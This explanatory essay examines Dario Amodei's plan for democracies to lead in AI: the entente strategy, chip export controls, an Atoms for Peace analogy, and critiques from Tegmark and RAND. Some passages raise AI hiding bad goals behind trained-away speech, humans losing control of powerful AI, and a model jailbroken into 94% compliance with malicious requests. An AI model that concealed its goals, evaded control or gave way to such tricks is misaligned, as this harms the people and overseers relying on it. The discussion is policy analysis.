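# How Dario Amodei Expects AI to Strengthen Liberal Democracy

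## The essay, its author and its chapter on government

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024 about what the world could look like if AI development goes well. Most of it concerns medicine, mental health and poverty. The fourth of its five parts, "Peace and governance", is about politics. Amodei wants democracies to be ahead when very capable AI arrives, and thinks that AI could then weaken authoritarian governments (autocracies), which restrict opposition and information and which citizens cannot remove by free elections. He also hopes that AI could make democracies fairer and better run.

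According to the biography on his website, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, worked at Google Brain, and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he had moved from biology to AI in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. In 2021, after leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Amodei thought a company that built AI carefully and still succeeded commercially would push its rivals to be careful too.

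In December 2026, Anthropic is among the leading AI developers. Its shares began trading on 19 November (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

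Amodei writes a great deal about the dangers of AI, and he begins the 2024 essay by explaining why. He thinks markets will bring many of the benefits anyway, while the size of the risks depends on what people do. He also thinks executives who praise their own product sound like propagandists. He wrote about the benefits this time because he believes people need something to hope for as well as something to fear. The essay describes a world in which people have already dealt with the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei looks back on it as the dream of a civilisation that had grown up safely. It is therefore not enough for critics of the essay to say that AI could go badly wrong. They have to show that the good political outcome would not follow even if AI stayed under control, or that the steps he recommends make the dangers worse.

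Amodei's worry about sounding like a propagandist applies most to the political part of the essay, because the plan there calls for close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and he runs one of those companies.

The essay's five parts cover physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. "Peace and governance" opens by supposing that the first three have gone well, so that disease, poverty and inequality are much reduced and people feel better. Amodei points out that humans would still be a threat to each other. His argument also depends partly on this supposition, because he expects better mental health, well-being and education to strengthen democracy, since all three are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders. If AI cures diseases in rich countries but leaves poor countries no better off, the case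 for the spread of democracy is weaker.

### Powerful AI and liberal democracy

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology and mathematics to programming and writing. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including giving instructions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise.

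The number of AI copies may matter more for politics than the intelligence of any one copy. Governments need many people to watch, persuade, judge and administer. A government with powerful AI could put millions of expert AI workers on any of those jobs at once, from reading citizens' messages to helping them claim a pension.

In 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and he wrote about the five to ten years after its arrival. AI has since met some of his definition of powerful AI. He gave proving unsolved theorems as one example, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, mentions a breakthrough by Anthropic that November on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei still wrote of powerful AI as a future development, likely if existing trends held for another year or two. Nearly all the evidence on AI and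 politics so far comes from systems weaker than the ones his essay is about. Disappointing results with those systems therefore do not refute him, nor would encouraging results show that the effect would survive once every government had something far stronger.

Amodei does not define liberal democracy. The term usually means a system in which voters choose their representatives and can remove them, while individual rights, independent courts and equality under the law limit what those representatives may do. Popular rule and protected rights can exist without each other. An elected government with a large majority can close newspapers and fill the courts with loyalists. Hong Kong under British rule had independent courts, but London appointed its governor.

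Amodei moves between popular rule and individual rights without remarking on it. When he writes about authoritarian states, he is mostly thinking of popular rule, such as people wanting to express themselves or dissidents bringing down a dictator. His discussion of existing democracies is mostly about rights and getting people what the law already promises them, except for his idea that AI could help citizens find common ground. He ends the chapter by imagining AI as a guarantor of liberty, individual rights and equality under the law. An AI could in principle secure all three for people who had no say in who governed them.

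### The argument of "Peace and governance"

Amodei begins with past hopes for peace and democracy that were disappointed. At the beginning of the twentieth century, people thought they had put war behind them, but two world wars followed. As the Cold War ended, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote of an "end of history", meaning that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as a form of government. Amodei remarks that this hasn't happened yet. Some twenty years before the essay, American policymakers believed that free trade would make China richer and that a richer China would liberalise. China did grow richer, but Amodei sees the world heading for a second Cold War with a resurgent authoritarian bloc. During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread through Arab countries from late 2010, many people thought the internet favoured democracy. Amodei now finds it plausible that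 it helps authoritarian governments more. He thinks economic and technical progress does tend to bring democracy and peace, but that the trend is very loose and countries often slide back.

The list is a slightly awkward one for him to begin with, because his own argument reuses two of its mechanisms. He also expects rising living standards to favour democracy and free information to undermine dictators. But he adds the condition that democracies must hold the most powerful AI, so that they can keep open channels of information that autocracies lack the technical means to block. The hopes for China and the Arab Spring had no such condition, and much of his case depends on how much difference it makes.

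In Amodei's argument, a coalition of democracies gains the lead in powerful AI through what he calls an "entente strategy". The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority and shares its benefits with countries that support the coalition. With that lead, democracies can counter authoritarian governments' propaganda and give people living under them information and AI services, including expert advice for dissidents. Over time, this moves more countries towards democracy. Democracies also use AI to address their own failings, by helping courts decide more impartially, monitoring for violations of basic rights, finding compromises among citizens, and helping people get the public services they are legally entitled to. If the international effort succeeds, he imagines an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union dissolved, in which Fukuyama's hopes are finally fulfilled.

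### How confident he is

Amodei is far less sure that AI will strengthen liberal democracy than that it will advance medicine. In biology, he expects AI to deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress that human researchers would have made in 50 to 100, and he names specific results, such as the elimination of most cancer. He bases his predictions for each field on how much additional intelligence would help and what else limits progress. He identifies five other limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, complexity that nobody can untangle, constraints from people and their institutions, and the laws of physics.

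Biology does well on this test. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make them, and often somebody could have made them much earlier. Scientists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This suggests to Amodei that progress is limited by a shortage of insight, which AI would supply in large amounts. He expects no more than a tenfold speed-up, and doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and clinical trials still take time.

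Amodei is less optimistic about poverty. He is "hopeful, though not confident", because corruption, weak institutions and distrust stand in the way. He is less optimistic still about politics, and sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will inherently advance democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will advance health.

Amodei's reason is that both sides in a human conflict can use AI. Unlike a tumour, a rival government can acquire AI of its own. If both sides become more capable, the gains may cancel out, or the technology may favour one side. He suspects it could favour autocrats, because he expects AI to make propaganda and surveillance much better, and autocrats rely on both. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely" and says that people who want it will have to fight for it.

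A few paragraphs later he writes that AI may "structurally favor democracy everywhere". This does not quite contradict his earlier view, because it assumes a world in which democracies already control the most powerful AI. He has given no general reason to expect AI to help democracy in the contest with autocracy without that control, and some reason to expect the opposite.

Amodei gives his weakest endorsement to his ideas for improving existing democracies. He calls them somewhat vague and says they may be "unrealistically utopian". The point about opponents explains this less well, because hostile states don't control how a democracy's courts and public agencies serve its citizens. Those institutions change slowly because of laws, habits, and the need for officials to agree, which is the fourth limit on his own list. He applies that limit at length to economic development but hardly at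 all to government. His background may also help explain the weak endorsement. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, calls himself an informed amateur in development economics, and claims no particular knowledge of politics. He suggests that a group of experts, including some from international relations, should write a better version of the whole essay.

Amodei's doubts make it hard to accuse him of overselling, but they do not make him cautious about what to do. He thinks things could easily go badly if left alone, so he treats the uncertainty as a reason to act, and his proposals include military superiority over authoritarian states. A reader can share all his doubts about the outcome and still want a stronger argument for seeking that superiority.

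### What he has written since

Amodei has come back to these questions in six longer pieces:

- *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025: a defence of US limits on chip sales to China, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had in some respects come close to American models.
- *The Urgency of Interpretability*, April 2025: a call for research into the inner workings of AI models, which he had counted on in 2024 for finding hidden bias in AI that assists courts.
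- *The Adolescence of Technology*, 26 January 2026: a survey of the risks, among them a dictator or a company using AI to seize power; Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described it as a sequel to the 2024 essay.
- *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026: proposals for legal limits on what governments may do with AI, and a fuller plan for the coalition of democracies.
- *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026: an appeal to slow the rate at which AI models gain new capabilities.
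- *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 30 November 2026: an outline for legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds better AI.

In September 2026 Amodei still wrote that AI could bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom", almost the phrase he had used two years earlier. His view of how fast AI should be developed has changed more. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain its lead partly by "scaling quickly". By the autumn of 2026 he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace, and democratic governments to seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. He still believes, as the 2024 argument requires, that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In November he gave this as one reason why stopping AI development altogether would be wrong.

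Amodei has also had to say more plainly that humans should stay in charge of AI. On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Amodei replied in a post the same day that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

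## The plan for democracies to lead in AI

Amodei described his plan for keeping democracies ahead in one paragraph of the 2024 essay, calling it his "current guess". He and Anthropic have since supplied much of the reasoning missing from that paragraph and changed parts of the plan.

### How the entente strategy works

The plan starts with chips, because AI models get better as developers train them with more computing power, and only a handful of companies can make the advanced chips this requires. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) lists the places that dominate the hardware supply outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Governments there could secure their own supply and refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to rival states. Meanwhile, their companies would train larger models as quickly as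 possible. Amodei thinks a clear lead would be worth having even if it was temporary.

The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the "stick." In June 2026, he imagined a country of 100 million AI geniuses that puts 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research, 10 million on making drones, and so on. An opponent three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect the weaker side. In January 2026, he wrote that AI might find a way to track nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches.

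The carrot is a share of AI's benefits, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. The 2024 essay's hopes for poor countries suggest how large those benefits could be, with economies growing by 20% a year in the best case and people healthier within a decade than those in rich countries are now. Each new supporter would leave the remaining adversaries more isolated. Amodei hopes they would eventually be better off giving up the competition, so that they too receive the benefits and no longer face a superior enemy.

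This is a better plan than simply outbuilding China, because it gives the other side a reason to stop competing. Amodei thinks a balance of power would not be enough. If several blocs had equally powerful AI, perhaps none could conquer the others, but each authoritarian government could still use its AI to make rebellion at home nearly impossible. He compares that world to the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which is divided among rival empires.

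### "Atoms for Peace" and "eternal 1991"

Amodei likens the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", the programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology that President Eisenhower presented to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) says the United States had a pioneering lead at the time. The original idea was to help countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology if they gave up military ones. The Soviet Union had a parallel initiative. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, provided the help and monitored how countries used it.

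Zelikow and colleagues judge that the programme had notable successes and failures. The best-known failure is India, which in 1974 exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

A coalition might keep more control over AI than Canada had over its reactor. Canada could not take the reactor back, but a company that runs its models in its own datacentres can cut off a foreign customer in minutes. This also gives other countries a good reason not to become dependent on the coalition.

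The two bargains also have different conditions. Eisenhower wanted countries to forgo a weapon, and a king or a ruling party could agree to that without endangering its own position. Amodei's coalition would want them to support the spread of democracy, and the governments it most needs to win over have the most to lose by agreeing.

If the plan works, the result would be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without an equal, and democracy spread quickly for some years, but the advantage did not last. Amodei thinks democracies might be able to turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one, because AI can help build better AI.

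The 2024 essay gives that answer little support. In a footnote, Amodei says he expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. By January 2026 he had changed his mind, writing that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially and that one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself within a year or two. If he is right, the leader could pull steadily further ahead. His later view therefore makes the "eternal" part of his vision more plausible than his 2024 view did.

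### What the plan depends on

Amodei has mostly argued that democracies can get a lead in AI by controlling chips, and has done less to show that this lead would give them power over other states. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter in war.

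Amodei has conceded part of this. He wrote in January 2025 that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could still take a commanding lead, partly because of its large industrial base and its ability to direct more talent and money to military uses. So the important question is how big an AI lead would outweigh China's industrial advantage. The comparison with swordsmen assumes a three-year lead, while *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on competition with China, aims for 12 to 24 months.

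A short lead may be enough in cyberwarfare. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. A hostile government that had such a model first could have used flaws like these to break into computers. A short lead is less likely to be enough for drones and ships, because somebody still has to build them, however good the designs are.

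The lead must also last long enough for the coalition to carry out the rest of the plan. Amodei thinks that denying chips to authoritarian states could slow them by a few years at most, since they will eventually make their own. In those years the coalition has to build superior forces, share the benefits widely, and persuade its adversaries that they can't catch up. It may not know whether its lead will last. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first gave a lasting advantage. Their beliefs about this affected how seriously they took options that could destabilise relations with China.

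Finally, the coalition's members have to remain democracies. If the strongest member stopped being one, the plan would have given military superiority to an autocracy. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that safeguards against governments turning their armed forces and intelligence agencies on their own people were already eroding in some democracies. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls his contrast between good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and points to the recent conduct of the United States.

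### Where the plan came from

In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei says that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on defence. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title since. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark attributes the name to both RAND and Amodei and argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests. Without the RAND paper, outsiders cannot tell how much of Amodei's plan came from RAND, or whether RAND's researchers stated its assumptions more explicitly than he did.

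The closest equivalent in print is an essay the Hoover Institution published in December 2024. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, president of RAND. Amodei thanked Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on his June 2026 essay.

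They agree with Amodei that the United States and its allies should secure a "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI, but their plan is defensive. They want governments to find out what the worst people and states could do with advanced AI, and to prepare countermeasures. They call this reaching "base camp", and they leave open whether governments should then push for the summit, AI that matches the best humans at nearly everything. In their proposed coalition, a few close allies would do the secret work, a larger group would supervise the supply of chips, and scientific cooperation would extend more widely still. They would welcome China into the group supervising chips if it set up its own AI safety institute.

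The Hoover essay is also more cautious than Amodei about the nuclear comparison. It says it is too early to divide countries formally into "haves" and "have nots" when the haves have yet to work out their own principles, and it notes that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement. It treats sharing AI's benefits with countries that accept safeguards as an idea worth considering but takes no position on it. It cites O'Keefe for the idea, from an article published in July 2024, three months before Amodei's essay. Amodei's plan differs most in its ambition, since he wants military superiority and hopes it will lead adversaries to give up competing.

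In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and they say explicitly that this is not a strategy for winning the race. In RAND's exercise, the participants most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an "entente", which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei means by the word.

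### The case for export controls

In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, argued in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025) that strong export controls on chips could help give the United States and "the free world" a historic advantage.

Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded while apparently spending much less than its American rivals. This seemed to weaken the case for the controls, because it suggested that chips might not matter much.

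In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that lower costs do not reduce the demand for chips. He guessed that better methods were making it about four times cheaper each year to train a model of a given ability. But better models are so valuable that AI companies spend as much as before, or more, to train them. So a country with efficient methods still wants every chip it can get. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. If China could not get millions, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

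This is a good answer to the argument from efficiency, but only if governments can enforce the controls. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. Anthropic's paper *2028*, published sixteen months later, gives less reassuring evidence. American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian datacentres. This required no smuggling, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

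Amodei and Anthropic see such loopholes as a reason to tighten the controls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls blocking chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action available. He rejects the idea that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology, because he believes China is determined to build its own industry anyway and sales would only help it in the meantime. Anthropic adds that China launched its big state chip programmes years before the controls. The controls therefore didn't create China's chip effort, though they may have intensified it.

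The January 2026 essay also gives export controls a new purpose. Delaying authoritarian states by a few years would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Amodei admits that taking time over safety is in real tension with staying ahead of authoritarian states. Any time the coalition uses for caution leaves less for achieving military superiority. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him about export controls but thinks Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

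In Anthropic's paper, the two purposes support each other. The company argues that when rival laboratories are closely matched, they feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead would relieve that pressure and make China more willing to talk about safety. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes and leads by 12 to 24 months. Its lead makes it a more attractive partner, so the coalition grows and strengthens the lead further. In the other, Washington has failed to act, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is winning customers in poorer countries with AI that is cheap and good enough.

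Anthropic cites figures that suggest America has a large advantage in hardware. In one analysis, Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

But the choice of scenarios favours the company's conclusion. The United States succeeds in the scenario where it follows Anthropic's advice and fails in the one where it doesn't. Anthropic leaves out the case a sceptic would want to see, in which the United States tightens the controls and China catches up anyway. The company also asks the government to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and to promote exports of American AI. Both measures would help its business, whether or not they help democracy.

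### What happened to the carrot

Sharing the benefits of AI was half of the strategy in the 2024 plan, but it nearly disappears from the next few pieces. The essay on DeepSeek mentions it only in a footnote, where Amodei says that everyone, including people in China, should benefit from AI, and that the aim is only to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. *The Adolescence of Technology* proposes five defences against the use of AI to seize power, and none of them is an offer to share its benefits. *2028* mostly replaces sharing with selling. Anthropic wants other countries to adopt American AI, partly because this would deny China those customers.

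Amodei offers the carrot again in June 2026, as part of a fuller plan for the coalition. Members would share chips and chip-making machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would agree on compatible safety rules, defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and cooperate when job losses in one country threatened others. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The benefits would spread through trade and common regulation. For example, members could harmonise their rules for approving medicines, so that new drugs reached patients sooner. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as a group of democracies walling themselves off. That is a little unfair, because Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join.

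The June plan still has few specifics for poor countries. Amodei says a coordinated approach "could help" bring AI's benefits to them. Atoms for Peace led to an agency with staff and inspectors, but he proposes no similar agency, no budget and no rule for how to divide the benefits.

He has also never reconciled the carrot with his views on poverty. Elsewhere in the 2024 essay, he writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer and did little for the developing world. That sounds like an unconditional duty, but the carrot only works if the coalition can withhold it. Suppose a poor country's repressive government refuses to join. The coalition can supply the country's people with new medicines anyway and lose some leverage, or withhold them and punish people who never chose their government. One solution would be to share medicines with everyone and reserve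 chips and the most capable models for members. The footnote on DeepSeek suggests this approach, but he has not developed it.

The promise to promote democracy has changed too. Under Amodei's 2024 plan, countries would support a strategy for promoting it, while under his June 2026 plan they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. He now thinks it is important that the most powerful countries are democracies, "or at least" that strong protections against such repression exist. He would start the coalition with like-minded democracies and then admit less aligned countries that met its standards.

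An authoritarian government could accept this more easily, at least on paper, but would find it harder to keep to, because some of the safeguards Amodei proposes rely on courts or legislatures that can overrule the government. He still holds the larger goal, and in January he raised the possibility that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

American policy has so far offered other countries less than his plan would, and has depended less on whether they are democracies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced AI chips many of them could buy. The rule raised concerns even in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, which are all democracies and NATO members (Turkel, *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*). When the Trump administration set out to replace the rule, the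 Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips as leverage in deals with countries that lean towards neither side.

*A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and celebrates this as a diplomatic breakthrough. Qatar is a hereditary monarchy. Its membership may be good for regional peace, but it would count towards Amodei's goal only if Qatar had to accept limits on repression to join.

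## Would a race for the lead be safe, and could the lead be held?

Amodei's 2024 plan assumes that democracies can race to build powerful AI and still control it. Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, rejected that assumption the month the plan was published.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark says he thinks a race to AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as humans, would be a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes.

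If the West follows the entente strategy, he argues, China will almost certainly race too. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to win. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first won't be able to control it. The argument holds whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040, as long as it arrives before a method of controlling it.

Tegmark sees two possible methods. One is to keep a much smarter system under control, for instance by proving mathematically what it will do. The other is to give it goals that match humanity's and make sure it keeps them as it improves itself. In his view, most of what companies call alignment does neither, because it trains models not to say bad things rather than not to have bad goals. A committed Nazi who learned never to reveal his views would still hold them. Tegmark also expected the first AGI to combine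 a language model with memory, code and other tools, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He would not accept that a company had a good plan but was hiding it from competitors, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AI to be under control. But a company confident of winning might still keep its plan secret.

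Tegmark points out that supporters of the entente accept that humans could lose control of AI and simply predict that this will not happen. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother rather than the "eternal 1991" Amodei hopes for.

His claim about China is weaker than his claim about control. China's chip programmes are older than the American export controls, so China might well race whatever the democracies did. In that case the entente would speed up an existing race. The race would be no safer, though Amodei would be less to blame for it.

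### Tool AI under national safety standards

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His examples include AI for medical research, self-driving cars and personalised education. He also counts today's military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. Countries would develop such tools at full speed and allow any that met national safety standards. Companies couldn't sell AGI until somebody showed how to control it, just as they can't sell a drug before regulators approve it.

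The standards would require the developer of an AGI to guarantee a numerical limit on risk, comparable to those Tegmark says regulators want for jet engines (a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour) and nuclear reactors (a risk of meltdown below 0.0001% per year). The rules would cover development as well as sale, like the rules for research that could start a pandemic. Tegmark thinks waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be worth it, since tool AI could provide nearly all the benefits in the meantime.

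He expects the United States and China to start by each restraining its own AI companies, rather than by signing a treaty. They would do this out of self-interest, just as they already regulate medicines and aircraft. Their regulators would later share what they had learned and harmonise their rules, and the two governments would press everyone else to follow.

This works only if both governments believe AGI is dangerous to whoever builds it. A government that trusted its own scientists to control AGI would have reason to build it, and might do so in secret. Tegmark does not explain how the other side would find out. There is also little sign yet of strict standards in China. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when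 testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse rather than loss of control, and Anthropic cites them to argue for a tougher policy on China.

Regulators would also find it harder to define a tool now than in 2024, because companies sell general-purpose models as agents that work alone for hours. Tegmark's test is whether people can control the system, so a model could stop counting as a tool from one version to the next.

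### Objections to the rivalry itself

Some critics would object to the plan's nationalism even if the AI stayed under control. Current Affairs argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people and does not make a country a threat to others, so Americans should ask whether China is aggressive. The magazine also accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one state arms to defend itself, a rival sees this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe.

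Amodei's answer to the first point, from January 2026, is that if one country's military had sole control of powerful AI, a conflict with it would be like a war between humans and mice. That advantage might tempt even a government that had never attacked its neighbours to do so. But the same reasoning applies to any country with such an advantage, and the entente strategy aims to give one to the democracies. Chinese leaders who accepted Amodei's account of powerful AI would therefore have good reason to fear his plan.

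The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policymakers shifted their concern in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular. They feared that China could gain unspecified strategic advantages by reaching AGI first. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts Amodei's view of the scale of the risks but says that governing risks that large must involve countries outside the coalition. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That body would need access to American and Chinese datacentres, which neither government would readily grant.

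RAND, which Amodei credited with the name "entente strategy", has since published several strategies that don't depend on winning a race to AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it should be preparing for a long contest between countries to spread AI through their economies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that accidents will be a normal part of using AI, and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive one.

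Other RAND authors are more concerned with avoiding war. Frelinger and Mueller propose a "rideout" strategy, which borrows from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons, without asking anyone to slow down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A state that expects its rival to gain permanent superiority has a motive to attack before that happens, so the entente could be most dangerous just before it succeeded.

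*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies and identifies steps worth taking under any of them. This hedging is sensible if nobody knows how much leading in AI is worth. But it could be a serious mistake if Amodei is right that AI will soon build better AI, because a country that had prepared only to cope with AI's effects might never catch up.

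### Amodei's reply

In January 2026, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company refused to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he thought authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce an agreement. He therefore proposed denying those countries chips and "spending" the time gained on safety, while common laws restrained competition among the democracies' companies.

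This does address the charge that both sides would cut corners. Tegmark imagines a close race in which each side is afraid to slow down. A side with a long enough lead can be careful, but it has to use the lead for safety, and in 2024 Amodei had recommended using it for military superiority.

Amodei also disagrees with Tegmark about how likely humans are to lose control. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably, or even probably, produce AI that seeks power, because it depends on AI pursuing a single goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models pick up many humanlike motives from human writing. He does worry about a more modest version of the argument, that training is unpredictable, more like growing something than building it, and that some of the strange behaviour it produces could be both persistent and destructive. He thinks developers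 can manage this risk, but by Tegmark's standard, a product that its makers describe this way should not be on the market.

### A worked comparison of the risks

An example with invented numbers can help show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that if democracies don't race, there is a 30% chance that an autocracy uses AI to dominate the world and a 5% chance that humans lose control of AI. If democracies do race, the chance of autocratic dominance falls to 10%, but the chance of losing control rises to 20%. Suppose also that autocratic dominance counts as 100 points of harm and that the two disasters can't both happen.

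| | Chance of autocratic dominance | Chance of loss of control | Expected harm if both are equally bad | Expected harm if loss of control is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't race | 30% | 5% | 30 + 5 = 35 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Race | 10% | 20% | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 40 = 50 |

Racing raises the risk of loss of control by 15 percentage points and lowers the risk of the other outcome by 20. It is therefore better only if loss of control is less than one and a third times as bad as the other outcome.

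The probabilities matter just as much. If companies were careful enough that racing raised the chance of loss of control only to 10%, racing would be better unless loss of control was more than four times as bad as autocratic dominance. But if the lead were so hard to keep that racing cut the chance of autocratic dominance only to 25%, racing would be worse even if the two outcomes were equally bad.

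A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought this was the crux, and guessed that Amodei puts the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody intervenes and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%. Those are not Amodei's own figures, but they fit his writing. He also thinks people might never be able to overthrow a dictatorship run with AI, which would make it closer in severity to losing control of AI.

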